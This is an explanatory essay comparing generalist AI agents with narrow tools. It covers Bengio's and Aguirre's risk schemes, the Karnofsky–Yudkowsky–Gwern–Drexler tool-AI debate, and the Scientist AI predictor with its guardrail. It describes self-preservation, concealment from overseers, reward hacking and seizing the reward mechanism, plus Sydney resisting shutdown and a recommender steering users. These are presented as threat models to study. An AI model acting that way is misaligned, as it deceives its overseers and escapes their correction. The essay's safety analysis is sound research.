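# Generalist AI agents or narrower systems: what each offers, what each risks, and what precaution requires

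## Generalist agents, narrow systems and the ways of limiting them

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. A generalist agent can do this for most of the tasks that people do, and the leading AI companies are trying to build one. Their critics want society to rely instead on narrow systems, which are competent in only one domain, or on systems that answer questions without pursuing any goal. The dispute is hard to settle because the wide knowledge and freedom to act that make a generalist agent useful would also make it hard to stop once something had gone wrong.

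### One task, four systems

Suppose a chemist is looking for a drug candidate that blocks a protein involved in a disease. Four kinds of AI system could help her.

A protein-structure predictor, such as the well-known AlphaFold, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and returns its likely three-dimensional shape. A chemist then studies the shape, finds a pocket where a small molecule might fit, and does the remaining work.

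A chat model has much wider knowledge. She can ask it which known compounds might fit the pocket, which of those are likely to damage the liver, and how to make the rest. She can also ask it about her tax return. The model only gives her text, so she still has to pick the compound and find someone to make it.

A narrow agent running a laboratory robot chooses which compounds to test, and nobody approves the individual experiments. The chemist sets a target, such as finding the strongest-binding molecule in a library of ten thousand. Overnight, the software selects a molecule, the robot mixes and measures it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The system can do nothing outside this one kind of experiment.

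The generalist agent gets the sort of instruction a company might give a new head of research, such as to find a drug candidate within a given budget. With an internet connection, it can read the literature, run the structure predictor, order compounds, email a contract laboratory, rent more computing power and write whatever software it lacks.

On the definition above, the robot's controller and the generalist are agents, while the predictor and the chat model are not. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed uses of the word "agent" and found no widely accepted definition, even among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use.

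Autonomy is how far a system acts without human approval, and it depends less on the model than one might expect. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy comes from how people configure the system, not from the tools it has. An agent can execute the trades in an investment strategy that a language model can only describe. The chemist's chat model could become an agent in an afternoon if someone added a scaffold, which is ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and take repeated steps.

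*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places AI systems on a scale with five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it determines how the program's functions run, and at the fourth, it controls whether the program continues and with which step. At the top level, it writes and executes new code. The robot's controller is one level below the top: people decide which operations exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. The generalist that writes its own software is at the top level. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, think nobody should build systems at that level, because in their analysis the risks to people grow with the control that people hand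 over.

Their five levels leave out generality, the range of tasks a system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a separate dimension, running from specialised agents to general-purpose ones that move between domains. This matters for the argument about limits because people often use "narrow" and "non-agentic" as if they meant the same thing. The robot's controller and a driverless car are narrow but are still agents, while the chat model is broad but is not an agent when used only for advice. People who ask for "narrow AI" are therefore asking for a different machine from people who ask for "AI without goals", and meeting one request could leave the other group's worry unaddressed.

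Chat models are hard to classify as agentic or non-agentic. A model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which normally gives it some. A non-agentic system, strictly defined, is one that its makers did not build to pursue goals, however broad its knowledge, so most chat products do not quite qualify.

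### Two accounts of what makes an agent dangerous

Two three-part schemes are used to judge which systems deserve the most worry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and they determine its capacity to change anything. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only estimates the probability of each label is not, though it acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one label double weight. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

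Their central claim is that a system needs all three properties to threaten loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop it. They argue that removing any one would eliminate most categories of that risk, but not all, since they also worry that narrow agents with complementary skills could collude. The claim is an argument, not an experimental finding, and because all three properties come in degrees, "removing" one will often mean reducing it. Presumably that is why their own design, a predictor without goals called Scientist AI, restricts affordances as well as eliminating goal-directedness. They describe the restriction on affordances as redundancy.

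In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) classifies AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He defines artificial general intelligence as the overlap of all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and he wants nobody to build it. He calls everything else "Tool AI", a looser use of the term than the older one, in which the machine supplies information or options and a person chooses and acts. His chapter *Engineering the future* gives an example of each property alone: an auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and he expects them to need serious management. He claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, and illustrates this by comparing a chainsaw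 with a pet tiger.

The scheme has become popular among safety researchers, perhaps because it makes familiar machines easy to classify. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and highly competent, but it could only drive, and it is hard to see how it would escape human control.

Applied to the chemist's four systems, the two schemes come out like this:

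| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure predictor | Almost none | None | Low | Low | High in one domain |
| Chat model, advice only | Few, through its readers | Some, from training | Low | High | High |
| Robot's controller | One robot | Yes | High | Low | High in one domain |
| Generalist agent | Internet and money | Yes | High | High | High |

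The table shows that the schemes agree about the generalist but differ in which properties they separate. Bengio and colleagues include generality in intelligence, so they treat a narrow system as one with restricted intelligence, whereas Aguirre separates breadth from competence. But his "autonomy" combines having goals with having the means to act on them, which Bengio and colleagues treat separately.

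The separation matters for a system that has wide knowledge and a goal of its own but runs on a computer with no network, where a person reads every answer before anything happens. By Aguirre's measure its autonomy is low. On the scheme of Bengio and colleagues, two of the three components, knowledge and goals, are fully present. The third, the ability to act, is not zero, because the system can still influence the people who read its answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out about isolated computers. Their scheme seems better for judging a confined system. Aguirre's seems easier to write a rule with, because an outsider can observe what a system does without approval but can hardly observe whether it has goals.

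### How a goal goes wrong

Both schemes assume that a capable agent might end up working against the people who built it. This could result from how the agent is trained. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for results, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The developers have to define that reward, and they can define it wrongly.

Suppose the chemist, who wants a drug, rewards the robot's controller for the strength of the signal in her binding test. She will get whatever produces the strongest signal, which could be a sticky compound that clings to every protein in the dish or one that happens to glow under the detector. Her error is called goal misspecification, and the system's exploitation of it is called reward hacking. Greater ability makes the problem worse, because a measure that tracks the real aim under weak optimization stops tracking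 it under strong optimization. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with an apocryphal nail factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, then huge, equally useless ones when the quota was set by weight.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a different goal that coincided with the intended one throughout training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and testing under the same conditions as training would not reveal it.

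Some faulty goals do little harm, but others become dangerous through the subgoals an agent adopts to pursue them. A long-running agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains money and computing power, and prevents changes to its instructions. So an agent that plans well enough may try to preserve itself and acquire resources, without malice and without being asked to. People are then an obstacle because they can switch it off. While it is weaker than they are, its best plan may be to conceal what it is doing. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models already behaved deceptively, mostly in situations that researchers had designed to elicit such behaviour.

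They add a theoretical result that, under what they call mild assumptions, an agent whose reward is stored on a computer within its reach earns the most reward over the long term by seizing the reward mechanism and keeping anyone from interfering. They compare this to training a bear with fish: the cub performs tricks for them, but the adult can take them from the trainer. The result describes the best possible policy for a reward maximiser, but does not establish whether training produces anything close to one.

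This doesn't give a probability, but it does show why the combination of properties matters more than any one of them. If the robot's controller has a badly flawed goal, the damage is limited to a cupboard of wasted reagents. A flaw in the chat model affects the world only if a chemist acts on its output, and the chemist may notice the flaw. The generalist has the knowledge to form a plan, the money and connections to carry it out, and no one checking each step.

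### Four limits, and what each removes

Developers can limit a system's knowledge, permitted actions, planning horizon or pursuit of goals. Bengio and colleagues discuss all four limits, which are not interchangeable.

Limiting knowledge means training a system on one domain, or having a broad model generate training examples for a narrow one. If the domain leaves out hacking and persuasion, the system lacks the skills it would need to escape its operators, even if it outperforms every human at chemistry. It can still do damage inside its domain. Limiting knowledge after training is harder. "Machine unlearning" methods suppress what a model knows about a dangerous subject, but fairly modest retraining tends to bring the knowledge back. Limiting knowledge also makes a system less capable. Learning systems gain a great deal from exposure to many fields at once, which is the scientific reason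 frontier models are generalists.

Another way to limit a system is to restrict what it can do without restricting what it knows. The robot's controller may move only its own pipettes, and a cautious company could let a generalist read the internet but not spend money. Engineers call such a confined environment a sandbox. Limits on actions are the easiest to impose and probably the easiest to lose, because each extra permission makes the system more useful and takes a minute to grant. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating internet access as a small concession, because human hackers can do so much with it and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

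Limiting how far ahead a system can plan is meant to stop it from taking control from people, since any plan for doing so would presumably be long and complicated. The limit does not prevent harm that takes one step, such as deleting a database. In early 2025, frontier models had this limit without anyone imposing it. They could match good programmers on tasks of a few hours but fell behind on longer ones. Companies were working to fix this because they wanted systems that could do longer work, such as drug discovery, which takes years.

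Removing a system's pursuit of goals is the most far-reaching limit. A system with no preference about how the world turns out has no reason to preserve itself or deceive anyone, however much it knows. Bengio and colleagues consider this the safest form of AI. They acknowledge that someone could still turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer automatically, and feeding back the results. A person could also still ask a system without goals how to make a weapon.

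They also include the guardrail, a check that can block an output or action judged too risky. Because it assesses each action separately, it permits a wider range of actions than a sandbox does, provided that it is at least as capable as the agent it checks.

The chemist's choice among the four systems depends on how much risk she removes by settling for less than the generalist, which varies with the limit she relies on, and on what she loses. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, meaning the usefulness, speed or money that people give up to make a system safer. Aguirre expects it to be surprisingly small because the world already has biologists and chemists, who he says mostly need better tools, though he grants that some cures would come later. The chemist would also have to decide without knowing the odds of catastrophe. Some researchers put the chance of one from superhuman AI above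 ten per cent, and others regard the danger as negligible. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. People who accept the rest of the argument still disagree about how much the principle can justify when the cures are uncertain as well.

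## The 2012 proposal to build tools instead of agents, and what happened to it

In 2012, the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the few organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI. Its supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, to assess it. Karnofsky (2012), GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, partly because he thought it had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

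As Karnofsky understood the institute's position, someone would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The machine would have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and would reshape the world to get the highest score. Since nobody could stop it, its makers had to get the formula right beforehand, and the institute wanted to work out how. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the formula. He thought complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no trial run.

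### A map program for every subject

Karnofsky proposed building AI that works like Google Maps instead. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking her would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to maximise anything.

Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in one step. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can build either version if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which he thought was possible in almost all existing software. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have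 listed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

Karnofsky saw no reason why this should stop being true as software became more intelligent. He thought a tool with general intelligence would do for any subject what Google Maps does for roads, and that people should expect advanced AI to take this form by default. He distinguished it from an "oracle", by which the institute's writers usually meant a machine with its own goals that people confine and question. People would have to outwit an oracle to keep it confined, whereas the tool he imagined would not want to escape. He had already discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who supported the institute, and they published an edited transcript of their conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

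Some supporters of the institute expected general intelligence to come from a program that rewrote its own code, which they thought would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Others pointed out that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could tell people what data it lacked, and that people could stop reviewing particular requests that experience had shown to be safe.

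He was less reassuring about competition. He had heard the objection that some people would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals, and he didn't deny it. He said that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, so he recommended security measures against people launching unsafe agents. That defends his criticism of the institute well enough, but it also means that tools would need protection from competitors who built agents. His answer about data has a similar weakness, since dropping human review one step at a time, as each step proves reliable, is a good description of how a tool becomes an agent.

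### Why showing a plan is harder than it sounds

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and acknowledged that the institute had no clear written answer to the argument about tools. Its best-known researcher then wrote one. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argued that a machine that only shows people plans sounds safe when described in English but much less safe once someone tries to specify it mathematically.

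The trouble begins with the search for a plan, because no program can examine every possible plan for a hard problem. It returns one that its method happens to find easily. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Counting the turns in a proposed solution is trivial, but researchers needed about thirty years to produce a program that could solve any position in twenty moves, and when he replied they still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner able to solve problems like that would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would be much less like a map.

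Someone then has to judge the plan. If a chess player asks the program Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the honest answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't check for themselves how the protein will fold. (A chemist could now ask a structure predictor, though she would then be trusting a second program.)

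An obvious fix, making the planner prefer plans that people understand and predictions that they find accurate, could still cause harm. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example borrowed from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die of it, and he kills himself in despair. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction of death was correct.

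The example damages Karnofsky's proposal less than it seems to, because it requires a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. His map program scores routes and displays the highest-scoring one, regardless of how the driver will react. But companies later built something close to the dangerous kind of system when they trained chat models by rewarding answers that people rated highly.

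Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software is naturally a tool. Computers reallocate memory without their owners' approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People think of software as making suggestions because they notice the programs that do. In his view, programmers design software to seek human advice only when the advice is worth the trouble and delay, and more often than not it isn't.

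Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, added a short argument in *Tools want to become agents*. He imagined someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The most powerful of those resources is the tool itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead the owner to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that the tool acts through him.

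The chemist from the previous section could encounter a harmless version of this. Suppose she asks her chat model for the quickest way to find a drug candidate, and it recommends connecting it to the laboratory robot and giving it a budget, which might be excellent advice.

One of Armstrong's readers objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on for ever. The reply was that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be to create an agent. Another reader asked at what point a tool becomes an agent, and nobody gave a definition that satisfied the rest. The title does claim too much. A program can rank plans without preferring that anyone follow them, and Armstrong's further suggestion that the tool might hide what its plan would do assumes it has preferences of that kind. This does not undermine his prediction that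 the owner will often have good reason to turn the tool into an agent. One reader anticipated this problem and asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time.

By 2016, Karnofsky no longer believed that the distinction was as important as he had thought. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and explained it in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Some of his reasons concerned other people's opinions. He had guessed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had something like the tool argument in mind. But when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book with a message much like the institute's, Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use that argument against it.

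His technical reasons matter more here. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also counted on people being able to see how a tool reached its answers, but deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, produced systems whose reasoning people could hardly inspect. He still thought tools had potential, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

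### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the fullest case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argued that agents would beat tools because they would be more intelligent and worth more money.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a whole process becomes when one part of it speeds up. If people take up a share *h* of the total time and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. For example, if a person's review of a trading program's orders takes up half the total time, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

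The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the machine improves. Suppose the chemist's software needs 24 hours to plan and run an experiment, and she needs one hour to approve it. Removing her approval saves only 4 per cent of the time, so there is little reason to remove it. If the software needs one hour, removing her approval doubles the speed. If it needs five minutes, the laboratory runs thirteen times faster without her.

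Apart from the issue of speed, the reviewer may stop adding anything. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by picking among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Reviewers can also lose the skill they need for reviewing, just as drivers who always follow a navigation system can lose the ability to find their own way.

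Chess is a favourable case for this argument, since the program can play millions of practice games and a bad move harms nobody. A hospital has reasons to keep a doctor involved even if she slows things down. Gwern expected legal rules and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. He pointed to American military drones. The Air Force had trouble finding enough pilots to oversee them, and by 2019, on his reading of Pentagon papers, the Pentagon had begun to retreat from the promise that a person would always make the decision.

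His YouTube example casts doubt on the whole distinction between tools and agents. YouTube's engineers had a system that predicted the next video a user would watch, and they replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from counting the later effects of each recommendation, including its power to "lead the users toward a different state". Only the newer system had learned to steer users, but both are tools by Karnofsky's test, because in each case a person looked at a list of videos and picked one.

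Gwern suspected the same of Google Maps, the original example. He reasoned that Google presumably runs constant experiments to increase use of the site, and that millions of drivers act on what it displays. He called it a "secret agent", which goes further than his evidence, because he inferred the experiments from Google's general habits. But the objection to Karnofsky still holds, because whether a person makes the final choice doesn't determine whether the system is pursuing a goal.

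Gwern began the more surprising argument, the cognitive one, with what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better where acting would help. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool. One of his conditions was that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also leaves out the cost of training the agent and the danger of having it, so it can't show that anyone should build one.

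Most of the argument concerns learning. A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from, and choosing is an action. Suppose the chemist wants to know the dose at which a compound starts to kill cells, somewhere between 0 and 100 milligrams. If she tests doses at random, she needs about a hundred tests to find the threshold to within roughly a milligram. A program that picks each dose based on the last result can start at 50, move to 25 or 75, and keep halving the range, so it needs only seven tests. In general, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error she will accept.

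Gwern found similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, a technique called attention, and how long to work on a problem before answering. Other software can design the network, select the most useful training examples, and adjust the size of each correction during training. A system that acts in the world can also reach situations that no existing data covers. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no human had recorded.

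He granted that all this is harder to build and can require much more computing power. A larger problem is that "action" in this argument covers everything from concentrating on one word of a sentence to spending money, and only some of those actions involve a goal in the outside world. The dose-finding program chooses every experiment, yet a schoolchild could write it, and it has no goal for what happens to the cells. Gwern's examples therefore show that systems learn better when they can make choices, but not that a system must have goals in the outside world to be intelligent, which is the claim the safety question depends on.

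### Drexler's division of labour

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, accepted that AI would automate whole tasks but denied that the result had to be one powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers kept picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals, an abstraction first developed to model human decision makers. He focused instead on how people produce AI systems through research and development and use them to perform tasks, which he called services.

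Drexler's slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, argue that AI can also automate research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks. A society that needs a new service can then have AI develop it. In his view, the ability to develop any service on demand already is general intelligence, although no single system has it. Some services might be agents, but the arrangement doesn't need an agent in charge.

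Bostrom had objected to this sort of plan in *Superintelligence*. He argued that the economy contains far too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that many of the tasks would change before the software was ready, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's answer is to automate development. Its success depends on whether making a new service is quicker than asking a generalist.

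Drexler later adapted the idea to language models in what he called the open agency model. He compared a single agent, which holds its goals and plans internally, with an organisation that divides the work among separate systems. In drug development, one of the tasks he had in mind, a chemist would give her goal to several models, which would propose different plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans and help people select one. Various agents would then carry out small parts of it, each with a budget and a deadline, while further systems checked the results and people revised the plan. The strategy would not be secret, because a plan has to be written down before other systems or people can act on it, and a badly explained plan would probably be rejected.

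This keeps some of what Karnofsky wanted while letting machines do the work. It is also a more realistic target than a world without agents, since Drexler thought single agents were suitable for narrow jobs such as driving. He claimed that merging all the roles of a large project into one opaque system would be costly and wouldn't simplify anything.

I'm not sure the roles would stay as separate as the diagram.

 

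Drexler noted that the same highly capable model could fill any or all of these roles, in which case a flaw in the planner would probably also appear in the critic. He also conceded that other people might still build dangerous agents, and that preventing catastrophe might take cooperation that is difficult to achieve. An owner who only wants a machine to go and make money has little reason to pay for committees of critics.

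### What happened to the predictions

Language models surprised both camps. Developers trained them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which is about as far from acting in the world as training can get, yet the models learned something about almost everything. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has argued along similar lines, in reply to Gwern, that most of the models' ability comes from prediction on static data, a fixed collection that the model had no part in gathering.

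In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked which side had been right. JP Addison thought both had been fairly wrong. AI had become more general than the supporters of tools expected, but it was "extremely non-agentic", and testers had to coax GPT-4 into taking steps that seemed obvious. He had expected such capable AI to require agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed that the models were so non-agentic. He argued that they predict human beings, who have goals, and pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

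Daniel Kokotajlo thought development was heading toward agents by default, unless people coordinated to prevent them. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, in 2028, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, and no coordinated slowdown explained it. The autocomplete part of that test is already settled, because companies now sell agents that write a program, run it, read the errors and try again without anyone approving each step.

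Hobbyists and start-ups first built scaffolds that gave existing predictive models the means to act. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of West's post observed that people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could, because there was so much money in it. From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning to train models on long mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result. This training made the models better at choosing what to do.

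This strongly supports Gwern's economic claim, because developers who already had a capable tool chose to spend heavily on making it an agent. It also confirms Yudkowsky's remark that programmers cut out human advice when they can. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could begin as a tool, but he mistakenly expected it to stay one.

Gwern's own use of Amdahl's law implies a limit to the economic claim, because an agent speeds up only the part of the work that it does. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time a software company needs to release a product, and testing, negotiation and sales take the rest. If an agent writes the code instantly, the company releases products about 1.4 times as fast, however many more lines of code it produces. Agents can therefore do far more work while their owners sell only modestly more, and companies may adopt agents well before they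 profit much from them. Companies also have a reason to hand over the remaining steps, since those steps now limit how fast they can release products.

The cognitive claim has held up less well. Gwern expected the best tool to be less intelligent than the best agent, probably because it could not choose its own data or experiments, but today's agents got most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had selected. He was more accurate about difficult reasoning. Models improved a great deal when reinforcement learning taught them to work longer on hard problems, and how long to work is one of the choices on his list. But a model can think about a proof for an hour without acting on anything outside the computer, so this improvement doesn't require the kind of agency that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

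In a note added to his essay, Gwern wrote that the people who rated GPT-3's and GPT-4's answers for training were easily fooled by material that was fluent but wrong, or that lay beyond their own knowledge. This suggests that having a person read every answer before acting on it is a weaker safeguard than Karnofsky assumed, even without deliberate deception by the model.

Drexler's forecast is the hardest to score. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his conceptual model fitted the world of 2023 quite well, though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. Companies divide work among AI planners, reviewers and workers, as he proposed, but they often use one general model for all the roles. They divide the work to get more out of their agents, and any safety benefit is a by-product.

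Developments since 2012 are evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would prevail by default, but they don't show that a powerful tool is impossible to build. Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues propose, is a deliberate attempt to build one, with a design that does not rely on a person reading the answers. Anyone who wants tools to prevail will still have to deal with competitors who build agents, a problem Karnofsky left to unspecified security measures.

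## Scientist AI: a proposal for a predictor without goals

The safety of Karnofsky's tool depended on the person who read its plans. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped develop deep learning, wants to make the answers trustworthy. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without any goal for what people then do about it. Bengio and colleagues described the design in 2025 without equations. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defined its central component mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and argued that training would very rarely produce a dangerous version of it.

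The 2025 paper gives three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to judge hypotheses and plan experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm. Researchers could use it to work out how to build superintelligent systems safely, a task that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

The short-term plan is to build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to propose ways in which a request could go wrong. The longer-term plan is to train a new system from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation. Work on both is proceeding at once, since nobody knows how soon agents will become hard to control.

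### From documents to a probability

People write to persuade, flatter and sell, and they are often wrong, so a language model trained to continue their text picks up their aims and mistakes along with their knowledge. To address this, Bengio's group proposes rewriting the sources before training to record who claimed what, which they call contextualization.

Suppose the chemist has found a promising compound but worries that it could harm the liver. A rival firm sells a similar drug, and its leaflet states that the drug is harmless to the liver. The training data would record this as a claim, in words such as "the manufacturer's 2021 leaflet stated that the drug is harmless to the liver", which is true even if the manufacturer lied. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements go in as plain facts. Everything else counts as a claim by default.

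*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical internet flooded with pages stating that the Earth is flat. Every such page would make an ordinary model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would only get better at predicting who makes it.

The 2026 paper lists requirements for the rewriting but gives no algorithm for it, and some cases look difficult. For example, a table of enzyme readings in a journal should be treated as claims rather than measurements if the laboratory was dishonest.

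The next stage, a neural network called the Predictor, takes a statement and some conditions and returns the probability that the statement is true under those conditions. The chemist therefore needs a more specific question than whether her compound is safe. She might ask how likely a patient's liver enzymes, which rise with liver damage, are to exceed three times the normal level if the patient takes 50 milligrams a day for three months.

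The Predictor should return a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from weighing every possible theory against the data. A theory's weight depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for what people observed:

weight of theory ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first term, the prior, halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so shorter theories start with more weight. If "the compound harms nobody's liver" is ten bits shorter than "the compound harms people with a certain gene variant", the shorter theory starts with 1,024 times the weight. The longer one has to fit the data 1,024 times better to match it. The final answer is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted accordingly.

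This averaging protects against overconfidence. When two theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training may settle on one of them, possibly the one in which the compound is harmless. The Bayesian average would still include the other theory's prediction of harm, with half the total weight if the two theories were weighted equally.

Nobody can list every theory, so the network has to approximate. Another component, the Explainer, helps by proposing hidden causes that might bear on the question. For the chemist, it could propose that the compound blocks the pump that carries bile out of liver cells. The Predictor might give this a probability of 40 per cent. It might then put the chance of high enzymes at 50 per cent if the compound blocks the pump and 5 per cent if it doesn't, which gives

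0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

The Explainer proposes other sets of causes, the Predictor evaluates those too, and the system averages the results to get a final figure of, say, 21 per cent. It can also show the chemist the proposed causes, so she can see what the figure depends on.

When a question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer has to include the possibility that the claim is true. Here it would consider "the rival drug is harmless to the liver" along with other explanations of the leaflet, such as that the manufacturer left out unfavorable results. This is how the system is supposed to learn what is true from data made up mostly of claims. A single fact about a drug can account for what hundreds of doctors, patients and regulators wrote about it, so a theory that includes the fact is more compact than one that explains each statement separately. Bengio and colleagues present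 this as an assumption that experiments should test.

Before the chemist sees the 21 per cent, ordinary software around the Predictor runs a guardrail check. The developers have chosen a harmful event in advance, such as a mass poisoning. The software obtains two probabilities of that event from the Predictor, the first if the system releases the answer and the second if it doesn't. It converts both into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracts the second from the first. If the difference reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

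Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Releasing the liver figure might raise the probability of a mass poisoning from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000, a difference of about 0.01 in natural logs, so the chemist gets her answer. Another user asks how likely a certain change to the molecule is to make a few grains of it lethal. If answering would raise the probability to 1 in 1,000, the difference is 2.3, so he doesn't get an answer.

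The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a misleading hypothesis does little harm if the Predictor correctly gives it a low probability. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a method in computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover supplies arguments and a limited but reliable verifier checks them. The Predictor also supplies the probabilities that the guardrail uses, so the system's safety depends almost entirely on how the Predictor was trained.

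### Training that ignores consequences

A good Predictor has to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own answers. Bengio's group wants to make sure that training never favours an answer because of the effects that answer would have, a condition they call consequence-invariance.

Chat models are trained on readers' ratings, which are effects of the models' answers, and flattery can get a high rating as well as accuracy can. YouTube's later recommendation system was also trained on the effects of its outputs. The Predictor would instead learn from a fixed set of data collected beforehand, and training would correct it only for differing from the posterior. Developers would not be allowed to choose between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out in use.

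Developers could add later events to the data for a new version, as ordinary observations. A business might find it harder than a research group to limit itself to this. If a company kept the versions its customers liked and dropped the rest, it would be selecting for the effects of the answers, even if the training code stayed the same.

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, the training must treat a Predictor and its counterpart with those futures swapped identically, so it can't favour the one that brings about a particular future.

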